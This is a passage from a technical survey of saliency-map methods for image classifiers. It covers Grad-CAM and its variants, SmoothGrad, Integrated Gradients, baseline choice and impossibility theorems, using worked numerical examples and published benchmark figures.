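The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a 14 by 14 grid. The input is 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Published heatmaps look smooth because of the interpolation in step 6, which adds no information about where the evidence ends within a cell. Some networks have coarser grids. *CAMERAS* (2021) puts the size of late activation maps at around a thousandth of the input, or about a 7 by 7 grid for an input of this size.

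Coarse maps are least accurate for thin and small objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a segmentation model, it missed the bicycles in one photograph, and they suggest that the 14 by 14 grid was too coarse to capture them. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker localisation of the original GoogLeNet to its 7 by 7 grid. Its localisation error was 60.09%, against 56.40% for their 14 by 14 version, although the original classified images better. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that the grid is the cause.

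An earlier layer has a finer grid but gives a worse Grad-CAM map. Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps for "tiger cat" from a series of layers in VGG-16 and AlexNet. Judging by eye, they found that the highlighted area strayed further from the cat at earlier layers. This is probably partly because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. An early feature map that detects vertical edges is active on the cat, the dog and the door frame, so its weight brightens or darkens all of them together. The problem is smaller for a late feature map that detects cat faces, because it is active mainly on the cat.

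In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between most adjacent layers and more where the grid size changed, so it helps to state which layer a map comes from, even for a single network. *CAMERAS* partly avoids the choice of layer by combining activations and gradients at several scales. Vision transformers require a different choice because they have no convolutional feature maps, and people apply Grad-CAM to a grid of tokens instead.

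### Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but not whether the network responded to its stripes. Selvaraju and colleagues tried to recover such detail by multiplying two maps of the same photograph, pixel by pixel:

Guided Grad-CAM = guided backpropagation map × enlarged Grad-CAM map

A pixel stands out in the product only if it stands out in both the guided backpropagation map and the Grad-CAM map. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation shows both animals whichever class it starts from. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" is close to zero on the dog, so multiplying by it removes the dog and leaves the cat's stripes, ears and eyes. The deconvnet can replace guided backpropagation in the product, but it produced more artefacts. In a study, people identified the class more often from Guided Grad-CAM pictures than from guided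 backpropagation pictures.

The Grad-CAM factor hardly varies between neighbouring pixels, so all the fine detail in the product comes from guided backpropagation and barely depends on the class. If the Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "lynx" both covered the same animal, the two products would show nearly the same stripes. The picture would therefore provide no evidence that the network used the stripes to choose "tiger cat" over "lynx", though a viewer might conclude that it did. The product is neither a derivative nor a contribution, because the guided map is neither. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that Guided Grad-CAM still gives convincing pictures after the network's weights are randomized.

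Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the altered backward rules in step 2 of Grad-CAM. The deconvnet's rule raised the localisation error from 59.65% to 83.95%. The guided rule lowered it slightly, to 59.14%, but made the maps less specific to the class. Most ImageNet photographs contain objects of only one class, so a localisation test on them can easily miss this loss of specificity.

### How well the maps locate objects

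Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with other methods on the localisation task of the 2015 ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC-15), where a wrong class again counts as an error. They kept the part of each map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. The table gives the errors on the validation images for the network's first guess. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of correctly classified images for which the box was wrong.

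| Method on VGG-16 | Localisation error | Classification error | Wrong box when the class was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 30.38% | 38% |
| CAM (retrained network) | 57.20% | 33.40% | 36% |
| Plain gradient | 61.12% | 30.38% | 44% |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 30.38% | 58% |

Contrastive marginal winning probability (c-MWP) passes probabilities instead of gradients down through the network, and the units in each layer compete for them. Grad-CAM outperformed the plain gradient using only a threshold, even though the gradient had the help of the colour segmentation that Simonyan and colleagues used. This is good evidence that late feature maps outline objects better than pixel derivatives do.

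Grad-CAM had a lower overall error than CAM with one guess because CAM's retrained classifier made more mistakes, so this lead is not evidence of better maps. When the class was right, CAM's boxes were wrong slightly less often. CAM also had a lower error when each method had five guesses, at 45.14% against 46.41%. Grad-CAM's advantage is that it works on an existing network without retraining.

CAM's lead over gradient maps depends on the network. With five guesses, Zhou and colleagues' rebuilt GoogLeNet had a localization error of 43.00%, against 50.55% for gradient maps on the original GoogLeNet. For AlexNet, whose classification had suffered most from the rebuilding, the two errors were almost equal (52.16% for CAM and 52.64% for the gradient), and with one guess the gradient did better. On the test images, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had an error of 42.9%, compared with 46.4% for Simonyan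 and colleagues' entry. Its error was 37.1% with a rule for choosing boxes that Zhou and colleagues had tuned on the validation images.

These figures are also old. *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2021) says class activation maps were still the usual starting point for locating objects with image labels alone, and adds features from early layers. *Online Refinement of Low-Level Feature Based Activation Map* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2021) also uses early features and reports beating previous methods by a large margin on ImageNet. But it trains a second model to produce complete outlines of objects, which is a different aim from explaining a given classifier.

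The pointing game is a simpler test that needs no box. It takes the brightest point of the map for a class and counts a hit if the point lies on an object of that class. The original version tests only classes that are in the picture, so it doesn't penalise a method for producing a vivid map for an absent class. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore made maps for the network's five highest-scoring classes and rejected a class if its map's maximum fell below a threshold. Rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. With a GoogLeNet trained on photographs of everyday scenes, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. The result depends on the raw size of the map's values, which normalisation for display would remove.

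Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities of the two animals fell to almost zero, yet the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the correct animals. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness. But it also means that Grad-CAM can produce a clear map for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability, and the two animal maps do not explain why the network chose "airliner".

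### A small example of averaging

Averaging the gradients can mark a cell that counts against the class. Suppose that a layer has two feature maps, each with a 2 by 2 grid:

A¹ = [[4, 0], [0, 4]], with gradients [[2, 0], [0, −1]]

A² = [[0, 3], [0, 0]], with gradients [[0, −1], [−1, −2]]

The average gradient is (2 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.25 for A¹ and (0 − 1 − 1 − 2)/4 = −1 for A². Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its average gradient and adds the products. The alternative is to multiply each activation by its own gradient before adding. The table shows both results before negative values are removed.

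| Cell | A¹ and its gradient | A² and its gradient | Grad-CAM | Cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Top right | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Bottom left | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4, −1 | 0, −2 | 1 | −4 |

With negative values set to zero, Grad-CAM gives [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and the cell-by-cell product gives [[8, 0], [0, 0]]. Grad-CAM makes the bottom-right cell as bright as the top-left one, although the gradient at the bottom right is negative. A¹ gets a positive weight because the gradient of 2 at the top left outweighs the −1 at the bottom right, and Grad-CAM applies that weight to the whole feature map.

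If a single fully connected layer without a bias follows these feature maps, the gradients are its weights, and the score is 8 − 3 − 4 = 1. Setting the bottom-right activation to zero would raise the score to 5, but a viewer of the Grad-CAM map would expect it to fall.

Cells with zero activation also affect the weights. The gradient of −2 in A² is at a cell where A² is zero, so it has no effect on this score, but it makes up half of the sum that is averaged to give the weight of −1. If that gradient were 0, the weight would be −0.5 and the score would still be 1.

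Selvaraju and colleagues propose a "counterfactual" map for finding regions whose removal would raise the score. They reverse the sign of the gradients and leave the other steps unchanged. In the example, the weights become −0.25 and 1, and the map becomes [[0, 3], [0, 0]]. The map highlights the top-right cell, which lowers the score by 3, but misses the bottom-right cell, which lowers it by 4.

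### HiResCAM and its guarantee

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, raised this objection and proposed the cell-by-cell product as a replacement:

H^c = ReLU(Σ_k (∂S_c/∂A^k) ⊙ A^k)

The symbol ⊙ means that each activation is multiplied by the gradient at the same cell. Applying the same formula at the pixels instead of a feature layer gives the gradient times the input.

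HiResCAM is guaranteed to divide the score exactly among the cells of its map, apart from the bias, if it uses the last convolutional layer and exactly one fully connected layer follows. The score is then a constant plus a sum of activations, each multiplied by its weight. The gradient with respect to an activation is that weight, so HiResCAM adds up the terms that belong to each cell. Before negative values are removed, its map therefore divides the score in the same way as CAM's. The guarantee doesn't hold with two or more fully connected layers, as in VGG-16, or at an earlier layer. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method that gives class-specific maps with such a guarantee for every network.

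CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same picture on CAM's architecture. The gradient there is equal at every cell, so averaging it changes nothing. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end with this architecture, so someone who uses the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet can ignore the dispute. Draelos and Carin had to remove the global average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 before they could compare the methods.

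They first measured how far each map was from the locations that the network used, on 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset with outlines of 20 kinds of object. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's was always 0, as the proof implied, because the reference map and the HiResCAM map come from the same calculation. The experiment therefore shows how much Grad-CAM's averaging alters the map in trained networks, but it is not an independent test of HiResCAM.

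Grad-CAM covered the objects better than HiResCAM. The average overlap between map and true outline, meaning the area they share divided by the total area they cover, was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM in the altered ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9% in the altered DenseNet. People who compared the maps side by side also found Grad-CAM's bigger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM map bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM map bigger in 14%, but for potted plants the figures were 22% and 68%.

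Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with an object must never be used to judge whether an explanation is correct. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks and overlaps poorly with the train. The same objection applies to the ImageNet localisation errors above.

The difference matters most when a reader draws conclusions from the highlighted location. In chest scans, Draelos and Carin found cases where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might distrust the model for a fault it did not have.

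### A network that cannot see part of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the methods on a network that could not use the bottom of the image. They removed the last max-pooling step from a network like VGG-16, which left a 14 by 14 grid, and permanently set to zero all the weights between the bottom nine rows of that grid and the next layer. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, therefore could not affect the output, so a correct saliency map should not highlight them. After training on ImageNet, the network's first guess was correct for 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network with those weights intact.

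They then made 100 composite photographs with an animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible strip, and generated 100 more realistic pictures of stacked animals. For each method, they divided the Euclidean norm of the map in the invisible strip by the norm of the whole map. The correct score is 0, and a uniform map would score about 0.49.

On the composites, Grad-CAM scored 22.7 and HiResCAM scored 0.0, and the generated pictures gave similar results. Grad-CAM fails for the same reason as in the 2 by 2 example. The gradients in the bottom rows are all zero, but the average over the whole grid is not, and Grad-CAM multiplies that average by the activations that the second animal causes in those rows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM is positive on average wherever the image causes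 any activity.

HiResCAM makes the opposite mistake on this network. Its map is blank over 61% of the picture, although only 24% is invisible to the network. The five rows of cells that still connect to the output correspond to about the top 80 rows of pixels, but their receptive fields reach down to row 170, about 90 rows further. A nose at row 120 could therefore change the score even though the map is dark there. Even when a map divides the score exactly among cells, enlarging it to the size of the picture does not divide the score exactly among pixels.

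### Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Score-CAM

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) changes how the gradients are combined into one weight per feature map. It addresses photographs that contain several objects of one class. In its example, a grid has 80 cells, and three feature maps respond to three parts or objects, with 15, 4 and 2 active cells. If the gradient is 1 at each active cell and 0 elsewhere, the Grad-CAM weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest object almost disappears next to the largest.

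Their remedy ignores negative gradients and gives each positive one a coefficient. For a network with only ReLUs and linear steps after the chosen layer, and a class score passed through an exponential function, the weight is as follows, up to a factor that is the same for every feature map:

w_k = Σ_ij a_ij · ReLU(g_ij), where a_ij = g_ij² / (2g_ij² + g_ij³ · Σ A^k)

Here g_ij is the gradient at a cell and Σ A^k is the sum of the whole feature map. In the example with 80 cells, if each active cell has the value 1, the three weights are about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, so the formula narrows the differences between the objects but doesn't remove them. On PASCAL VOC 2012, Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept the part of each map above a quarter of its maximum and measured how well it matched the boxes around the objects. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.38 and Grad-CAM 0.28, on a scale where 1 is best.

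Grad-CAM++ does not fix the fault that HiResCAM addresses. In the 2 by 2 example, the only positive gradient is the 2 in A¹. Its coefficient is 4/(8 + 64) = 1/18, so A¹ gets a weight of 1/9 and A² gets 0. The map is [[0.44, 0], [0, 0.44]], which looks identical to Grad-CAM's after normalisation. On the partly blind network, Grad-CAM++ scored 28.8, worse than Grad-CAM.

LayerCAM gives every cell its own weight, as HiResCAM does, but sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying them by the activations. The two methods agree on the 2 by 2 example but differ when one feature map raises the class score at a cell and another lowers it. If the products there are 5 and −5, HiResCAM shows 0 and LayerCAM shows 5, although the cell has no net effect on the score in a network that ends in one fully connected layer.

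The main purpose of LayerCAM is to make the finer grids of earlier layers usable. It does this with local weights, which can brighten an edge on the cat but not a similar edge on the door frame. In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues combine maps from several layers, taking the rough position from the late ones and fine detail from the early ones. *Few-Shot Hyperspectral Aphid Detection via FastGAN Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes the method as particularly effective for small or subtle features, the kind an aphid detector has to find.

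Score-CAM drops gradients altogether. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, object that gradients can vanish when a unit saturates, and that a large average gradient need not mean a large effect. In one of their examples, the feature map with the highest Grad-CAM weight of three, on an animal's head, raised the class score least when they kept only the region it highlighted. Score-CAM therefore measures that effect directly:

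1. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the photograph and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply the photograph by it, which keeps the regions where the feature map is active and darkens the rest.
3. Run the network on the result and record how the class's output compares with that for a baseline image.
4. Turn these differences into weights with a softmax, and add up the weighted feature maps.

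Score-CAM needs one forward pass for each feature map, so a layer with 512 maps takes 512 passes. Wang and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by blanking out half the pixels in each. The class's output fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM, 45.5% with Grad-CAM++ and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. The test favours Score-CAM somewhat, because the method chooses its weights by masking the photograph in much the same way.

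Score-CAM still uses one weight per feature map. In the 2 by 2 example, A¹ has the same value at the top left and the bottom right, and A² is zero at both, so any such method makes the two cells equally bright. The softmax also makes every weight positive, so the top-right cell lights up too, even though A² lowers the score there.

| Method | Weight on an activation | Map for the 2 by 2 example | Score in the invisible strip (0 is right) |
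|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of its feature map | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of the positive gradients of its feature map | [[0.44, 0], [0, 0.44]] | 28.8 |
| Score-CAM | Effect of keeping only what its feature map highlights | [[4a, 3b], [0, 4a]], with a and b positive | 19.9 |
| HiResCAM | Gradient at its own cell | [[8, 0], [0, 0]] | 0.0 |
| LayerCAM | Gradient at its own cell, if positive | [[8, 0], [0, 0]] | Not measured |

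For a network that ends in global average pooling and one fully connected layer, CAM is exact at the level of the cells and takes almost no extra computation. Draelos and Carin recommend it for those networks, and HiResCAM for other networks with a single fully connected layer. For a network like VGG-16, none of the maps in the table is guaranteed to be exact. A quick check is to compute Grad-CAM and HiResCAM from the same backward pass and compare them. If a region appears in only one map, the difference arises because Grad-CAM averages the gradients over locations and HiResCAM does not.

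## Averaging many gradients with SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

The gradient maps in the previous sections all use derivatives taken at a single point, the photograph itself. These derivatives can differ wildly between photographs that look identical, which makes the maps noisy from pixel to pixel. They are also zero where the score has saturated, even for a feature that raised the score. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging gradients over slightly perturbed copies of the photograph. Integrated Gradients averages them along a line from a baseline image to the photograph, to detect features that raised the score before it saturated.

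The function that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses to show saturation, which rises and then stays flat, is a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The derivative is 1 until x = 1 and 0 afterwards, so it is 0 at x = 2, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues traced the noise to derivatives that fluctuate with tiny changes to the input. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a photograph, too little for a person to notice, and moved from the original to the noisy copy in small steps. The classifier was right at every step, but the derivatives for one pixel's three colour channels changed greatly. This is unsurprising in a ReLU network, because the derivative jumps whenever a unit turns on or off, and ordinary training does nothing to smooth it.

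SmoothGrad replaces the gradient map M(x) with an average over n noisy copies of the photograph:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ_k M(x + ε_k)

Each ε_k is a fresh array of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a share of the range from the darkest to the brightest pixel value. On the Inception v3 classifier, 10% to 20% noise gave the best balance between a clean map and a sharp one, though the best level varied between photographs. Maps changed little beyond 50 copies, so a SmoothGrad map takes about 50 backward passes.

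Smilkov and colleagues chose these settings and judged the results by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. The same averaging also improved the look of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation maps. These comparisons don't establish that the smoother maps are more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing removes accurate information.

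Sarpong and Commey show that if the derivatives keep their signs, SmoothGrad estimates the exact gradient of a different, smoothed model, whose score at x is the average score of all noisy copies of x. If software takes absolute values before averaging, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. For example, suppose a pixel's derivative is 1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half. The signed average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 1, so the pixel appears bright because of the fluctuation that SmoothGrad is meant to remove.

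The noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range, where the network was not trained. At a noise level of 20%, a mid-grey pixel leaves the range in about 1% of the copies, but a black pixel leaves it in half. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps to this and reports an out-of-range share as high as 12.62%.

SmoothGrad does little about saturation. If x ranges from 0 to 2 in the example above and the noise is 15% of that range, then σ = 0.3. A noisy copy of x = 2 has a non-zero derivative only if it falls below 1, which happens about 4 times in 10,000, so the averaged gradient is about 0.0004. With more noise, more copies would fall below 1, but the noisy images may no longer resemble the photograph.

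### Gradient times input

The products of derivatives and pixel values add up to the score in a ReLU network without biases, and Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, give a short proof. Multiplying every pixel by a positive number λ multiplies every activation, and hence the score, by λ:

f(λx) = λ f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives:

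Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = f(x)

The three-unit network from the section on backward rules has no biases, so this must hold for it. For class A, the gradient is (3, −5) and the image is (2, 1), so the products are 6 and −5, which sum to 1, the score for A. For class B, the products are −2 and −5, which sum to −7.

This network is a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's claim that the products add up to the score only if the model is linear. Most real networks do have biases, including VGG-19, a relative of VGG-16. Gupta and Arora summed the products in VGG-19 for different classes on one random image and found that the sums rose roughly in line with the logits, though they had no theory to explain it.

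Gradient times input still fails under saturation. In the one-ReLU example, it gives 2 × 0 = 0.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image x′, often black, and fades it into the photograph x. It averages each pixel's derivative over the whole fade and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. With a black baseline, α = 0.3 gives the photograph at 30% of its brightness.

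In the one-ReLU example, suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The path passes through the points 2α. The derivative is 1 while 2α is below 1, and 0 afterwards, so its average over the path is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in input, 2, gives an attribution of 1, where the plain gradient gave 0.

This equals f(2) − f(0), as it must. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the score of the photograph minus the score of the baseline:

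Σ_i IG_i = f(x) − f(x′)

The proof uses the chain rule to write the score's rate of change with respect to α as Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in the score. The integral of each term in the sum is one pixel's attribution.

A computer replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. If m = 5 in the example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the derivatives are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The attribution is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is 20% too low. With 25 points it is 0.96. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the values in the map should add up to the difference between the two scores. Every user should check this and use more points if the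 totals disagree. The check detects only numerical errors, so a map that passes can still rest on a poor baseline.

### What the baseline decides

Integrated Gradients assigns zero attribution to any pixel that has the same value in the photograph and the baseline, because x_i − x′_i is zero. With a black baseline, it therefore cannot highlight black pixels, however much the classifier depends on them. Gradient times input has the same limitation. Switching to a white baseline would make white pixels the ones it cannot highlight.

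Changing the baseline can also reverse the sign of an attribution. The table shows the Integrated Gradients attributions for the three-unit network's class A score on the image (2, 1), with pixel values from 0 (black) to 2 (white).

| Baseline | Score of baseline | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Grey (1, 1) | −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| White (2, 2) | −4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

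Depending on the baseline, the second pixel counts against the class, not at all, or in its favour, and every row satisfies completeness. Brightening this pixel lowers the class score, so its grey value gives a lower score than black and a higher score than white.

The choice of baseline affects how to read published maps. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows a map for a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The interiors of lesions are negative and their edges positive, which the paper interprets as evidence that the network focuses on the boundary. But the baseline was black, so a negative value means only that going from black to the lesion's actual colour lowered the score along the path. Healthy retina would be a more natural baseline and might give different signs.

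The same paper gives two rules for choosing a baseline: its score should be near zero, and it should contain no signal. The second rule excludes images subtly altered to get a low score, because the alteration would leave traces in the map. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects the first rule. An object detector outputs box coordinates, and a black image does not bring those near zero. The paper allows any image as a baseline, provided the reader understands the map as explaining the difference between the input and the baseline. This is mathematically right, since completeness holds for any baseline. The first rule is convenient for probabilities, where a value near zero means the network does not detect the class. A logit of 0 has no such meaning, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

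Common alternatives to black include the average image, which is a uniform grey for ImageNet, and a blurred copy of the photograph. *FRInGe* (2026) cites Pascal Sturmfels and colleagues' argument that each baseline encodes a different notion of a missing feature. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data, instead of relying on one. A pixel's attribution is then forced to be zero only if the pixel matches every baseline. In the small network, averaging over the three baselines in the table gives (3, 0). The second pixel's −5 and 5 cancel, so the average hides how much its effect depends on the baseline.

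Another response is to choose a baseline that fits the question. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains pathology-slide classifiers that receive each patch of tissue as a list of learned features. An all-zero baseline may have an unintended meaning for such features, and the dataset average tends to favour the more common class, so for a slide with a tumour, the method takes its baseline from slides without one. The map then highlights what distinguishes this tissue from healthy tissue, which is closer to what a pathologist wants to know than a comparison with zeros.

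### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT also divide a total among the inputs, but they use altered backward rules in a single pass. LRP starts with the class score and splits each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what each input added to the unit's weighted sum. The total stays the same from layer to layer, except for what biases and numerical safeguards absorb. On the three-unit network, the basic rule gives the pixels 6 and −5 for class A, the same as gradient times input, and Gupta and Arora cite proofs that the two methods agree in general for ReLU networks without biases. DeepLIFT also runs the baseline through the network and replaces each ReLU's slope with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. In the one-ReLU example, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the slope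 becomes 0.5 and the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. This matches the Integrated Gradients result without needing a path. Other researchers have since written relevance rules for attention layers.

### The axioms

The case for Integrated Gradients rests mainly on axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should arguably have. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* turned to them because no experiment it considered could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the effects of unnatural test images. Besides completeness, it requires the following:

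- Sensitivity: if the photograph and the baseline differ in one pixel and have different scores, that pixel gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this at x = 2 in the one-ReLU example.
- Dummy: a pixel that never affects the score gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their layers are arranged.
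- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.
- Symmetry: if swapping two pixels never changes the score, and they have equal values in the photograph and in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

LRP and DeepLIFT fail implementation invariance. The paper gives two small networks that compute the same function but get different attributions from each method. The chain rule makes true derivatives independent of the intermediate steps, but it does not hold for the finite differences these methods use instead.

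By a theorem from the economics of cost-sharing, the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together are path methods, which add up gradients along some route from baseline to input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that the straight line is the only single path that also guarantees symmetry, but an average over several paths can be symmetric too. Take f = min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller input all along the line. Raising the inputs one at a time, in both orders, and averaging the results gives each input half the credit. Both answers satisfy every axiom, and the paper calls preferring one of them "somewhat subjective".

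*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives Integrated Gradients from other sets of axioms. Sarpong and Commey think this supports treating Integrated Gradients as the standard path method, but point out that each proof considers only a set of methods chosen in advance.

### Paths other than the straight line

The path affects how credit is divided even when the baseline stays the same. In the earlier example of f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), a straight path from a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input half the credit. If x₁ rises first, f stays at 0 until x₂ rises, so x₂ gets the whole credit of 1. Raising x₂ first gives all the credit to x₁ instead.

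Most work on paths aims at cleaner maps. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the straight line collects noise because it fades in fine texture at the same rate as large shapes, and networks are so sensitive to fine texture that gradients become erratic early on the path. Their method uses singular value decomposition to write the difference between photograph and baseline as a sum of simple patterns ranked by size. The path brings in the largest patterns first, with some overlap between them, and needs only one decomposition per image. Among earlier methods, Guided Integrated Gradients first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients, and Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred photograph and gradually sharpens it. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) keeps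 the model's true gradients but weights them differently in the average.

Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps and better scores than other path methods. They state that their path is optimal only for reconstructing the image from few patterns, and that this does not make the attributions faithful to the network. Their claim to preserve all the axiomatic guarantees of Integrated Gradients goes too far, because their symmetry proof covers only flips and rotations of the whole image. Consider the image [[1, 1], [1, 0]], a black baseline, and a score equal to the product of the two top pixels. Those pixels are interchangeable and equally bright, and the straight-line path of Integrated Gradients gives each 0.5. Adding the patterns strictly one after another instead gives the left pixel 0.28 and the right pixel 0.72.

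### The impossibility theorems

People often take a positive attribution to mean that raising a feature would raise the score, and an attribution of zero to mean that the feature does not matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither inference is valid in general for methods that satisfy the axioms of completeness and linearity. Integrated Gradients is one such method. Another is SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different sets of other features.

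The one-ReLU example already shows the problem. At x = 2 the attribution is 1, yet raising x further does nothing. A second function makes it worse:

g(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

At x = 1 with a baseline of 0, g has risen from 0 to 1, so its attribution is 1. The identity function has the same attribution there. But g is decreasing at that point while the identity function is increasing, so the attribution doesn't indicate whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output.

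The general proof extends this idea by showing that, for any behaviour near the photograph as one feature varies and any attribution for that feature, some model has both. The model's behaviour further away, towards the baseline, can be adjusted until the total matches the chosen attribution. If someone uses attributions to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the score rises with this feature" and "the score falls with this feature", the rates of correct answers under the two hypotheses add up to at most 1 in the worst case over possible models, which is no better than a coin toss.

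The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent functions. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. The theorem does not apply if the model is known to be linear.

The worst case over all possible models may not describe trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether each method could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and whether it could identify the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance on both tasks in almost every case. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some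 of the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, whereas people usually read a heatmap by region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments do not show how well attributions for whole regions work in practice.

Integrated Gradients satisfies both of the axioms in question, and its attributions correctly divide the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. The result shows that this division cannot be relied on to make predictions about nearby images. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for small enough changes, the plain gradient can perfectly separate features to which the score is sensitive from those to which it is not.

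*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. The proof relies on there being equally good models that rank the features differently.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then testing the model directly. For example, to find out whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark, one can vary the watermark's pixels and rerun the network. They calculate that for ten pixels, and a model whose output never changes faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and never report a false one. This takes far more computation than an Integrated Gradients map and tests only one small part of the image.

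## Making maps for vision transformers and image-text models

The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients need only derivatives, so they run on a vision transformer without changes. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation depend on ReLUs, and Grad-CAM depends on a grid of convolutional features. A standard vision transformer has neither, so Grad-CAM needs adapting, and several newer methods use the transformer's attention layers instead.

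### Patches, tokens and attention

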